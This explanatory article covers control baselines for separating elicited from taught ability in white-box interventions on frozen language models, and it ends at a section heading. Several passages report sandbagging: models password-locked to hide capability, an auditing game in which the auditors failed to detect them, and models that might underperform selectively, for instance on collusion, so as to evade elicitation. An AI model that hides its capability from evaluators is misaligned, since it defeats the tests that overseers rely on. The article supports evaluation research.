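# Control baselines for telling elicited ability from taught ability in white-box interventions on language models

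## What a gain from a white-box intervention can mean

A white-box intervention on a language model is a change to its inputs, embeddings or activations that an evaluator finds using the model's weights, gradients or activations. The weights stay frozen. For example, an evaluator may add a vector to the activations, or put a few artificial word-like vectors in front of a question, and find that the model scores higher on a test.

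A higher score after a white-box intervention can reflect elicited ability, which the model already had but failed to show, or taught ability, which the model lacked until the intervention or the data used to fit it supplied it. Both can produce exactly the same score. To tell them apart, researchers run control baselines, in which they repeat the procedure with one ingredient removed or scrambled. Any gain that remains must come from something other than that ingredient.

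*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes activations and gradients in white-box access, and describes interventions inside the network as one way for evaluators to find dangerous capabilities that testing through inputs and outputs misses entirely.

### Inside a frozen transformer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. It receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up an embedding for each token, which is a vector (a list of numbers). An embedding has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 model and several thousand in larger models. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which applies attention, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward network, which works on each position separately. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*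 (2023) describes each layer as adding its result to a running "residual stream" of vectors, and the model as decoding the final vector into a prediction of the next token. The intermediate vectors are called the model's activations, or hidden states.

Training uses gradients to set a model's weights, the numbers that determine what each layer computes. A gradient measures how much the model's error would change if a given weight moved slightly. An evaluator can also compute gradients for an activation or an input vector, and so optimise either one without changing the weights.

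### Three kinds of intervention

A steering vector is a fixed vector added to the activations at chosen layers and positions:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $v$ the vector and $\alpha$ its strength; *Steering Awareness* (2025) uses this form at a single layer and token position. The simplest way to get $v$ is to run two contrasting prompts, say one about love and one about hate, and subtract one activation from the other. Other methods fit $v$ by gradient descent. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) got a positive average effect from all seven prompt types they tried, but the effect varied a lot between samples and often ran opposite to the intended direction.

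A soft prompt is a sequence of input vectors that correspond to no real token. The evaluator optimises them by gradient descent and places them before the embeddings of the question:

$$E'(X) = [V; E(X)]$$

The notation comes from *Beyond Confidence* by Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026). $E(X)$ denotes the embeddings of question $X$, and $V$ denotes the 10 or 20 optimised vectors. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers each give about 82,000 adjustable values. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) point out that a soft prompt can incorporate signal from any number of labelled examples. According to *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025), a soft prompt can also occupy regions of the embedding space that no natural-language text reaches.

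A latent perturbation is an optimised change to hidden states inside the network, often a different one for each input:

$$z = z_0 + \Delta z$$

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GradCuit*, append a stock sentence about solving the problem step by step, take its hidden states $z_0$ at a middle layer, and optimise an offset $\Delta z$ to them separately for each question. They make at most ten updates, guided by the model's own assessment of whether its answer is right. *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* (2025) instead shifts hidden states towards those that a pre-trained classifier labels as the desired mode of reasoning.

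Whether a gain reflects elicited or taught ability probably depends less on the type of intervention than on what was used to fit it. Yu and colleagues use no correct answers, and neither do Gu and colleagues, who optimise their soft prompt to make the model's predictions confident and stable. By contrast, a soft prompt fitted to ten thousand questions with their answers could absorb information from each of them.

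### Where 22 points can come from

A frozen model might get 40% of a set of four-option questions right, and 62% with an intervention. Blind guessing would give 25%. The 22-point gain could come from one or more of these sources: the answer format, the most common answers in the fitting data, other regularities in that data, new computation built from generic parts of the network, or an ability the model already had.

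Format is often a large source of the gain. A scoring program has to extract the answer from the model's text, and it counts a right answer as wrong if it can't find it. Suppose the program fails to read 30% of the frozen model's outputs. The frozen model's 40% score then comes entirely from the readable 70%, on which it is right 57% of the time. If the unreadable answers are correct as often as the readable ones, an intervention that only makes them readable raises the score to 57%, which accounts for 17 points of the 22-point gain.

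With ordinary step-by-step prompting, Yu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B scored 73.0% on the mathematics test MATH-500 when it had to put its answer in a box, but 43.4% when it had to reply in JSON, a structured data format. Their latent perturbation raised these scores to 77.2% and 68.6%. Anyone who ran only the JSON version would report a gain of 25 points, on problems most of which the frozen model could evidently already solve. Some of the JSON loss may come from worse reasoning rather than unreadable answers, but the model had the ability either way. A baseline score below chance is another warning sign. Gu and colleagues measured 20.2% for the unmodified Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions on which random guessing would average 25%.

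The scoring program can affect a result as much as the model does. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) describes an evaluation loop that goes back and reads a letter from the text if the correct answer is a letter and the program has extracted something else. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), which trains weights rather than keeping the model frozen, measures the effect of format directly by comparing its method with training that rewards only correct format. For one model, the format reward raised one of five benchmark scores from 17.9% to 24.0% and changed the other four by 1.3 points or less, so the effect has to be measured for each test.

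An intervention can exploit the most common answers almost as easily. Suppose the model in the example has the answer to 20% of the questions and guesses on the rest, which gives 20 + 80 × 0.25 = 40%. If option C is correct on 35% of the questions it guesses, an intervention that makes C the default guess raises the score to 48% without teaching the model anything about the subject. Steering vectors can carry this kind of preference. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), which studies models writing multiple-choice questions, builds vectors that shift the model's representations towards a chosen answer position. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found an unintended preference in vectors extracted from two-option questions. They worked better when the desired answer was under a particular letter, and this bias often explained a large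 part of the variation between examples.

Other regularities are harder to spot: the correct option may tend to be the longest, or questions on one topic may share an answer. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (2021) showed that simple statistical models can pick up such patterns from the training data for a test of factual knowledge, and examined whether optimised prompts exploit them too. The survey *Give Me the Facts!* (2023) does not settle whether optimised prompts do better because they leak new knowledge into the model, but notes that some can retrieve facts even from randomly initialised models, which have learned none. In the extreme case, the vector holds the content itself. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) fits a separate vector for each sentence to make a frozen model as likely as possible to produce exactly that sentence.

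New computation is hard to classify. A trained network contains general-purpose machinery, for instance for copying an earlier token or comparing two strings, and an optimiser with enough freedom might combine such pieces into a procedure that the model never carried out before. Whether the model "already had" that capability depends on which rival definition of latent capability is used. The small size of an intervention does not settle the question. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) starts from the finding that trained steering vectors can match fully fine-tuned models on reasoning. These vectors contain few numbers, but training on reasoning tasks selected those numbers, so they may have done more than switch on something that was already there.

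The remaining possibility is that the model already had the ability but did not use it on the test. It may not have worked out what kind of answer the test required. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren et al., 2026) gives the example of "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4" and "a simple addition problem" are both correct replies. One worked example can show a model that already knows how to add which kind of reply to give.

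Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) make a larger claim of this sort in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*. They compared base models with "thinking" versions that further training had taught to reason at length, and added steering vectors to the base models at selected moments. Steering recovered roughly 76% of the gap between the two models on mathematics tests when the further training was reinforcement learning, and 11% when the thinking model had learned by imitating another model's reasoning. They ran good controls on two of the reinforcement-learning pairs. For those pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap, a randomly chosen vector from the same set recovered 20–28%, and random directions of the same length made the base model worse.

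So the gain does not come from just any disturbance. But Venhoff and colleagues fitted the vectors to the thinking model's next tokens, and the thinking model still determines when to steer and which vector to use while the base model works on each problem. They argue that a handful of vectors, applied to 5–12% of tokens, cannot hold enough information to produce the answers. This seems right as an argument against memorised answers, but it is less convincing against step-by-step guidance from a model that can already do the task.

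### The two errors

An evaluator who misreads a gain may credit the model with already having an ability that the intervention added, or dismiss a real latent ability as an artefact of the method.

Dismissing an elicited ability as taught is the more obviously dangerous error, because a developer may then release a model with fewer safeguards than it needs. *Bits That Count*, an ICML 2026 paper, reports that eliciting an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to comparable performance, sometimes only a single training example. People with few resources can therefore elicit a latent ability. Yet Donoway and colleagues note that a model with a latent ability can start with the same score on an ordinary test as a model without it. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that current tests cannot in general rule out a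 given harmful capability.

Falsely crediting a model with an ability also causes problems. It can lead to unwarranted restrictions on the model, and it makes the elicitation method look more powerful than it is. People are then too reassured when they later use the method and find nothing.

Both errors occurred in an exercise that Taylor, Black and colleagues ran at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic and reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025). Sandbagging means concealing true capabilities during a test. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password, and another team had to identify the sandbaggers. Using transcripts, prompts and activations, the second team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed a sandbagger and wrongly identified all three harmless models as sandbaggers.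 When it was also allowed to train the models, it classified two correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the full performance of every sandbagger, but it sometimes raised the scores of harmless models too, so a higher score was weak evidence that a model had been hiding ability. To avoid the same confusion in their own setup, the organisers required each password to raise the score by at least ten points and to contain no information about how to solve the task.

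Published results differ on whether steering can bring out hidden abilities. An earlier benchmark, *The Elicitation Game*, found that it failed to do so, while *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a different steering method does as well as fine-tuning on password-locked models. An evaluator who had trusted the earlier result might have taken a failed steering run as a sign that the model had no hidden ability.

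### Net gain

The basic quantity for comparing a real intervention with its controls is the net gain, which is the gain from the real intervention minus the gain in the strongest control:

$$\text{net gain} = G_{\text{real}} - \max_c G_c$$

In the running example, suppose an intervention fitted only to produce readable answers brings the model from 40% to 47%, and one fitted to shuffled answers brings it from 40% to 51%. The same procedure on an untrained network raises its score from 25% to 29%. These three gains are 7, 11 and 4 points, so the net gain is 22 − 11 = 11 points. The subtraction uses gains rather than final scores because the untrained network starts lower.

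Yu and colleagues report the scores needed to calculate both the gain and the net gain. Averaged over five models and three benchmarks, ordinary prompting scored 60.5%, adding the stock sentence without optimising anything scored 62.0%, moving its hidden states in random directions scored 64.2%, and the full method scored 66.6%. The gain over ordinary prompting is therefore 6.1 points, and the net gain over random directions is 2.4. The full method beat the random one in 14 of 15 settings and tied in the other, though each figure comes from a single run. The random steps were also not matched in length to the optimised ones. Judging from the paper's settings, they were much shorter, because the optimiser moves each coordinate by roughly the learning rate, while a random step has about that length in total across all coordinates.

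The other 3.7 points came from random directions, which contain no information about mathematics and so cannot have taught the model any. The random variant gets several attempts at each question and stops when the model accepts its own answer, which may be enough to explain the improvement. These points are still subtracted, because net gain measures what the particular fitted direction contributed. A small net gain is therefore weak evidence that the ability is absent.

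Net gain can also be too high. If one control accounts for a format effect and another for an unrelated effect of common answers, subtracting only the larger effect leaves the smaller one in the net gain. A control that includes several suspected sources of gain at once helps, as does giving every control a matched budget, meaning the same data, number of adjustable values and amount of search as the real run.

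| Control | Source of gain it removes |
|---|---|
| Fit for readable answers only, right or wrong | Answer format |
| Always give the most frequent answer | Most common answers |
| Fit on shuffled answers | Format and common answers together |
| Use a random-weight model | Regularities in the fitting data that need no trained ability |
| Use a control task, with the same inputs but randomly assigned answers | Information stored in the intervention, and some new computation |
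| Test on a held-out task | Regularities peculiar to the fitting data |
| Use random directions of the same length | Effects of any disturbance or extra attempt |

Control tasks come from research on probing classifiers, small models trained to read a property out of a network's activations. A net gain that remains after every control in the table can still come partly from new computation built from generic trained parts. A random-weight model has no trained parts to build from, and the randomly assigned answers in a control task may require different computation from the real questions.

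## Choosing what "the model already could" is to mean

If an intervention builds new computation out of old parts, whether the model "already could" do the task depends on how that phrase is defined, and no further control can settle the definition. An evaluator therefore has to write down the claim the gain is meant to support before choosing controls.

In the running example, one evaluator may want to claim that the frozen model would have found the answers behind the 22-point gain itself, given more attempts. The obvious check is to sample the frozen model many times. Another evaluator may want to claim that a criminal with one graphics card and a free week could get the model to 62%. Repeated sampling does little to test that claim. This evaluator needs to know what resources it took to find the intervention, and whether the model scores as well on new questions.

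There are at least five readings of the phrase, and they disagree on real cases.

### Accessibility

An ability might count as latent if the frozen model already shows the right behaviour sometimes and the intervention only makes it more frequent. Li and Liu (2026) develop this reading in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. They write about post-training, the further training of a model's weights after its initial training on text (pretraining). But their criterion compares what a model can produce before and after a change, so it extends to steering vectors and soft prompts.

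A language model gives some probability to nearly every string of tokens, including every correct proof, so in a strict sense it "can" produce anything. Li and Liu therefore define accessible support as the set of behaviours that a model can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search, optimisation and departure from the original model. In their terms, a change elicits a capability if it shifts probability among behaviours already in this set, and creates one if it enlarges the set.

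Their argument borrows the form of free energy from physics. Suppose training looks for the output distribution $q$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{F}(q) = \mathbb{E}_{q}[E(x,y)] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model's distribution over answers $y$ to a question $x$. The "energy" $E$ is low for answers that the training signal favours. The KL term measures how far $q$ departs from $p_0$, and $\beta$ sets the price of departing. If the signal is a reward $R$, the energy is $-R$ and the solution is

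$$q^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,p_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\left[\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right]$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward.

That factor can be very large. Suppose the original model gives the right answer 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 99% of the time, the right answer earns one more unit of reward than the wrong one, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of the right answer by $e^{10}$, about 22,000, which raises its probability from 1% to 99.6%. Even a rise that large is therefore compatible with pure elicitation. But if the right answer had started at one in a trillion, the same factor would raise it only to about two in a hundred million.

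Li and Liu describe four regimes. In the easiest, the model already behaves as desired most of the time and training stabilises the behaviour, as with many changes of format or style. In the second, "tail reweighting", the behaviour is too rare to show up in a single attempt but appears under repeated sampling. They think people are especially likely to mistake this regime for the creation of a new behaviour. In the third, the behaviour lies behind a barrier of unlikely intermediate steps, as is often the case with long reasoning or multi-step tool use, and reaching it takes search, feedback on partial solutions or outside information. In the fourth, the model gives the behaviour no probability at all, so there is nothing to reweight.

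To test for tail reweighting, they propose sampling the original model more times and checking whether the behaviour appears. The usual measure is pass@N, the share of questions answered correctly in at least one of N attempts. They also want comparisons to be fair, so if a reward-based method can select rare successes, the method it is compared with should train on selected successes too. A matching control for the latent perturbation of Yu and colleagues would sample the frozen model equally often and use the model's own assessment to pick the answer.

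Pass@N can overstate ability on multiple-choice tests. Sixteen random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 99% of the time, so pass@N is informative only if answers are open-ended or the evaluator also grades the working.

A deeper problem is that what counts as accessible support depends on the budget. If the budget includes optimising a soft prompt, then anything a soft prompt achieves was accessible by definition. If it covers only sampling, a password-locked model could fail thousands of attempts while still having the full ability. Li and Liu accept that accessibility depends on the model, the sampling method, the evaluation signal and the compute budget, so they argue that a capability claim should specify the mechanism behind the gain. That seems fair, provided the evaluator fixes the budget before the run and excludes the intervention being tested.

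The formula describes only training that penalizes moving away from the original model. Steering has no such penalty unless the evaluator imposes one, and a long enough vector can push a model far from its usual outputs. The paper also argues a position and reports no experiments, so it gives a criterion but no evidence that any particular gain meets it.

### Cost

On one reading of "the model already could", an ability is more latent the less information or data it takes to reach. In Taylor and colleagues' exercise, for example, a single demonstration unlocked each sandbagging model, and one demonstration could hardly have taught a model a whole skill.

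In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measure task complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help. Donoway and colleagues instead measure how much generalisable information training extracts from the labels.

This reading usefully puts very different methods on one scale. People have argued that a model "already knows" a task because a thousand examples, a change to under 1% of its parameters, or a well-designed prompt is enough to adapt it. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat all of these as ways of finding a short program.

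This reading also helps with an old dispute over the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn almost all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches them which format to use. Critics reply that scores on many tasks keep rising through extensive post-training, which would be odd if the ability were already there. When ability is judged by the length of the program needed to reach a given score, both sides have a point. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that pretrained models could reach strong scores, but sometimes only with programs gigabytes long, and that post-training shortened the required programs by several orders of magnitude.

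So an ability can be more or less latent, with no obvious threshold. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no principled way to choose a program length and score that would count as "superficial", so they report the whole trade-off between the two. That doesn't give a regulator the yes or no they may need, but they can base a threshold on something else, such as the resources of a likely attacker.

The more serious objection is that a model can also learn some new things by training few parameters. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) trains the embedding of a single invented word, such as "~kidmode", which makes a model explain things in very simple language. The embedding has 4,096 trainable parameters, while LoRA, a common method of light fine-tuning, used 3.4 million in a comparable run. The model could presumably write simply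 before training, but it could not have known what "~kidmode" meant. A small parameter count alone therefore doesn't distinguish the old ability from the new association.

The natural reply is to subtract. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the information that a model contains about a task as

$$I(T_\delta;\theta) = C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$$

where $C(T_\delta)$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches score $\delta$ on task $T$ without the model, and $C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$ is the length with access to its weights $\theta$. Explaining language processing to a child would take a very long program without a model, so the saving is large and most of the "~kidmode" behaviour was latent. If one line of ordinary code could perform a skill, the model cannot save much, however quickly it learns.

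This handles the objection in principle, but nobody can compute either length exactly. Researchers can put an upper bound on the length with the model by writing a program that uses it. For the length without the model, they mostly rely on the plausible assumption that tasks such as school mathematics are hard to program from scratch.

### Mechanism

The mechanism reading concerns what happens inside the network, which neither sampling nor cost measures. On this reading, an ability is latent if the gain comes from using representations that pretraining built, meaning patterns in the hidden states that track something about the input. Venhoff and colleagues make this kind of claim when they say that base models already know how to reason. On their account, the steering vector triggers a process the model already has, and a model without that process would not respond.

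Models can represent information about a request before they start to reply. *Structured but Silent* (2026) fitted linear classifiers to the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to predict three properties of the outside capabilities that a request calls for: their source, the transformation they perform and their effect on the world. The classifiers got all three right on 94% of 920 test requests, using hidden states from before the reply began. The best layers were between a fifth and halfway through the network. If a model represented a requirement this clearly but its answer didn't reflect it, using a vector to make the model act on that representation would be elicitation in a fairly literal sense.

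A loose criterion based on mechanism is too easy to meet, because the weights are frozen and every gain therefore depends on something that earlier training built. A criterion based on information is just as easy to meet. In theory, as Vergara-Browne and colleagues note, a transformer's hidden states preserve everything in its input, which is why researchers who study representations ask how easy the information is to extract. For example, a hidden state that preserves a chess position contains enough to determine the best move, but the model may have no procedure for finding it. A classifier that reads out a property may also have learned to do part of the task itself.

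A defender of the mechanism reading can ask for causal evidence. The evaluator would identify a representation that the frozen model uses on questions it gets right unaided, then remove that representation while the intervention is running. If this eliminates the gain, and removing other directions of similar size does not, the intervention probably works through something the model was already using.

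This is stronger evidence than a high score, but it requires knowing what to look for. Researchers have candidate representations for simple properties of text, but no list of the ones a model needs to plan a chemical synthesis. Even a successful removal doesn't settle whether the model already had the ability if the intervention connects two existing representations that weren't connected before.

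### Disposition

In everyday use, saying that someone can swim means roughly that they would swim if they tried. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts this idea from philosophy to language models.

Harding and Sharadin start from a definition that they think most machine-learning researchers use implicitly: a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under at least some conditions. This is much too generous for white-box interventions, because a soft prompt that stores the answers counts as one of those conditions. They illustrate the problem with the example of Kevin, who reliably separates Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised the labels of these particular vases, or he may be picking out the ones in bad condition, which happen to be the forgeries. Either way, his score is no evidence that he can detect forgeries.

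They therefore add a condition. A model is able to do a task if, under some background conditions, such as a prompt and a sampling method, its outputs reliably succeed when they are best explained as directed at the task. They use "trying" as shorthand for being directed at the task, without implying that a model has a will.

To test whether a model is trying to do a task, an evaluator checks that its output changes when the input changes in ways that matter to the task, and stays the same when the input changes in other ways. Suppose a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?" Replacing 23 with 24 should change its answer, while asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" should not. A model told to always answer "57" gets the original sum right but fails the test when the numbers change. The evaluator discards outputs that fail and measures accuracy on the rest, repeating this under several sets of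 conditions. Reliable success under one set is enough to count the model as having the ability, though Harding and Sharadin warn against relying on that result if the model tried on only a narrow range of questions.

This lets an evaluator split a gain into the part due to more attempts and the part due to better attempts. Suppose the frozen model in the running example tries only 60 of 100 questions and gets 40 of those right. If an intervention makes it try 93 and it still succeeds on two in three, its score rises to 62 even though it is no better at the questions it tries. Harding and Sharadin interpret worked examples in a prompt partly this way, as getting the model to try the intended task. They think step-by-step prompting instead raises the success rate among attempts. That need not amount to teaching, because their definition requires only that the model succeed under some conditions.

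Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and weights, and treat prompts as conditions. On their account, fine-tuning produces a different model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the original, though good evidence if the tuning took very little compute. Steering vectors and soft prompts are harder to classify. A steering vector leaves the weights alone but changes the computation, and a soft prompt gives the model input vectors that no text could produce. If these count as conditions, reliable success shows that the frozen model has the ability. If they create a new model, the evaluator must again argue from how much compute the intervention took.

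Philosophers have a standard counterexample to defining ability as "would succeed if it tried". A nervous person may dance well when not thinking about it but flail whenever they try. For language models, Harding and Sharadin imagine safety training so effective that no prompt could make a model attempt hate speech. The model seems to have lost the ability, yet it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Harding and Sharadin therefore require some action that is practically available to the model and would lead to success if tried. They measure availability by how probable the action is for that model, which is close to Li and Liu's accessible support.

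The behavioural test also works poorly for tasks such as translation, where almost any change to the input matters. Harding and Sharadin expect evaluators to sometimes have to look inside the model to decide what an output was directed at. Disposition is probably the best account of what people ordinarily mean by "can", but to measure it, evaluators will often have to use accessibility, cost or mechanism as well.

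### Risk

On the risk reading, a safety evaluator may care only about what an actor with a given budget could obtain from the model, and not about what "can" ordinarily means. If a criminal could get dangerous help from a model for a thousand dollars, it makes little difference to the victims whether the money paid for elicitation or teaching.

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how badly particular models will score on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. It distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. One, "human-bounding", is to estimate what a malicious person could get out of a model by prompting it, training it or building tools around it. For this estimate, it doesn't matter where the ability came from, and the evaluator mostly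 has to compare their own labour and skill with the malicious person's. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors is probably a match for the likely pool of lone terrorists.

"Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates what the model itself might do if something in deployment unlocks behaviour that it did not show in testing. For this purpose, where a skill came from matters a good deal. Nobody will install the evaluator's soft prompt in the deployed system, so a skill that exists only because of that prompt is weak evidence about the system, and counting it makes the estimate needlessly high.

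The post applies one argument to all "capability-specific fine-tuning", in which Redwood Research includes optimising a soft prompt or a latent layer. Such fine-tuning can reveal what a sandbagging model can do only if a model that would underperform on the test tasks is also likely to underperform on the training tasks, and training then removes the underperformance. Removing it may be easy, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. Redwood Research expects that supervised training could teach this rule with few examples, much as a few examples are enough to remove refusals.

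Other parts of the argument are less secure. Suppose a developer splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between the two sets. A model that sandbags only on colluding with other models will go undetected if that task is in the test set. Human demonstrations can also be worse than the model's own best strategy. For example, AI agents on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks, called the scoring function about eight times as often as human participants did. And under reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying the strategies that would earn it a high score. The post treats the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question. A failed soft prompt should probably reassure an evaluator even less than failed fine-tuning of the weights, because a soft prompt has far fewer adjustable numbers.

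Redwood Research also notes that training a model on the task the developer wants to measure may teach the task rather than elicit an existing ability. Reducing the overlap between training and test tasks avoids this, but raises the chance that the model sandbags only on the test tasks.

The main objection to the risk reading is that it needs an upper bound on the model's capabilities, which no evaluation can provide. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations establish only lower bounds, so safeguards must go beyond the demonstrated capabilities, and nobody can be certain how far. The announcement of *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have repeatedly elicited latent capabilities from models, sometimes long after release.

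Redwood Research answers by narrowing the claim to a fixed deployment and repeating the evaluation as methods improve. This is reasonable while the weights stay secure on the developer's servers, but much weaker once they are public, because the developer can't retract them and no red team can stand in for every researcher who might work on them.

The risk reading also needs a comparison with what the same actor could do without the model. Otherwise, any trivial skill that someone could add to the model with little effort would count as a dangerous capability.

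### A cheap new skill under each definition

Redwood Research suggests that even GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could probably learn to make harmful behaviour depend on whether "2024" appears in its prompt. To isolate the conditional part, suppose an evaluator fits a soft prompt to a frozen model so that it replies "A" if a question mentions 2024 and "B" otherwise. With the soft prompt, the model follows this rule on nearly all new questions, whereas without it the model replies "A" or "B" at random. Was the skill already latent in the model before the soft prompt was fitted?

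| Reading | Most relevant control | Was the date rule latent? |
|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | Sample the frozen model repeatedly | No, if the behaviour is the rule |
| Cost | Compare the cost with and without the model | Cheap to reach, but the model saves little |
| Mechanism | Remove the representation of "2024" | The parts were, the link was not |
| Disposition | Change the year, then the wording | Yes, if a soft prompt is a background condition |
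| Risk | Compare with what the actor can do without the model | Obtainable, but adds almost no risk |

Whether a behaviour is accessible depends on what counts as the behaviour. Each single reply is accessible, because the frozen model produces both replies all the time. But random replies would follow the rule on 20 questions in a row only about one time in a million.

On the mechanism reading, pretraining almost certainly gave the model a way to represent "2024" and to notice it earlier in the text, but the connection between the year and the letter "A" came from the soft prompt. Removing that representation would destroy the gain, which could be mistaken for evidence that the whole ability was latent.

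Disposition is the most generous reading. Changing the year flips the reply and rewording the question doesn't, so the model passes the test for trying, and it succeeds reliably. A modern instruction-following model could probably apply the rule if someone stated it, which supports crediting it with the ability, but GPT-2 might well fail.

A control with shuffled answers would not resolve the disagreement. A soft prompt fitted with "A" and "B" assigned at random would score about 50% on new questions, while one fitted to the real answers would score nearly 100%. The net gain of close to 50 points would be a real effect of the fitted rule. It would still depend on which claim the evaluator wrote down whether that gain is also evidence of something the model "already could" do.

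## How probing research separates the representation from the probe

Researchers faced a version of this problem with probing classifiers, or probes, before steering vectors became common. They train a probe to predict some property of a text, such as whether a word is a noun, from a frozen network's hidden states. A high score may come from what the network represents or from what the probe learned in training, much as a gain from a soft prompt may come from the model or from the prompt.

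The simplest probe is linear:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state for one word, the researcher trains $A$ and $b$, and softmax turns the result into a probability for each label. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) probe adds one or more layers between $h$ and the output, so it can combine features of $h$ in ways that a linear probe can't.

### Why a good probe score is ambiguous

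High probe accuracy shows that the hidden states contain enough information to predict the property, but not that the network uses this information, as Barez, Wu and colleagues stress in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models. It doesn't even show that the network computed the property. If the hidden state for a word only identified the word, a probe could still learn from labelled examples that "table" is usually a noun and "slowly" an adverb, and would tag most words correctly.

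*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) probed LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were standard before transformers, for parts of speech and for a much finer set of 1,327 grammatical labels. One LSTM had random, untrained weights. With all the labelled data, the best trained network beat it by only 3 points on parts of speech and 8 points on the finer labels. With 1% of the data, the untrained network fell below every trained one, and also below a baseline that gives each word its most frequent label in the training data. The best trained network scored only 2 points lower on parts of speech and 9 points lower on the finer labels than it had with all the data.

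Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe could recover the neighbouring words from the untrained network's hidden states and, given enough data, memorise which combinations of words go with which labels. To check, they trained probes to identify the neighbouring words, and probes on the untrained network did this better than probes on any trained one.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An untrained network is a control that changes the representation. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, keep the trained network and change the labels instead. They probed ELMo, a language model with two LSTM layers on top of word vectors that ignore context. The real task was to give each word in a newspaper text one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The control task works as follows:

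1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one tag at random for each word, with common tags more likely than rare ones. "Run" might become a preposition.
3. Give the word that tag at every occurrence, in the training and test sentences alike, whatever the context.
4. Train a fresh probe of the same design on these tags and measure its accuracy on the test sentences.
5. Subtract this accuracy from the accuracy on the real tags.

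The result is the probe's selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

ELMo cannot have learned the tags in pretraining because they are random. Each word keeps its tag, so the probe can memorise the tags and apply them to new sentences. If every occurrence had its own random tag, no probe could beat guessing on the test sentences, and the control would not distinguish a probe that memorises well from one that memorises badly.

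On the first ELMo layer, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and an MLP with one hidden layer scored 97.3%. On the random tags, they scored 71.2% and 92.8%. The linear probe's selectivity is therefore 26.0 points and the MLP's only 4.5, so the MLP's score on the real tags is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

Hewitt and Liang also tested a harder task, finding the word that each word depends on grammatically. The control version randomly assigns each word a fixed target, which is the word itself, the first word of the sentence or the last. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so it learned the arbitrary targets slightly better than the grammatical ones.

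Making a probe smaller often improves its selectivity. Cutting the part-of-speech MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 45 or fewer raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was then the most popular way to constrain probes, did not help.

Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's two layers with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's own word vectors:

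| Hidden states | Linear accuracy | Linear selectivity | MLP accuracy | MLP selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The second layer may have learned something about parts of speech, even though an MLP probe is no more accurate on it than on the untrained network. The linear probe's accuracy on random tags falls from 75.7% on the untrained network to 65.2% on the second layer, so individual words are evidently harder to identify there. The probe must therefore get its 96.6% on the real tags partly from something other than word identity. Hewitt and Liang offer this as an alternative hypothesis rather than a proof. It seems plausible, but it implies that the control score depends on the network as well as on the probe.

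### Measuring effort as well as accuracy

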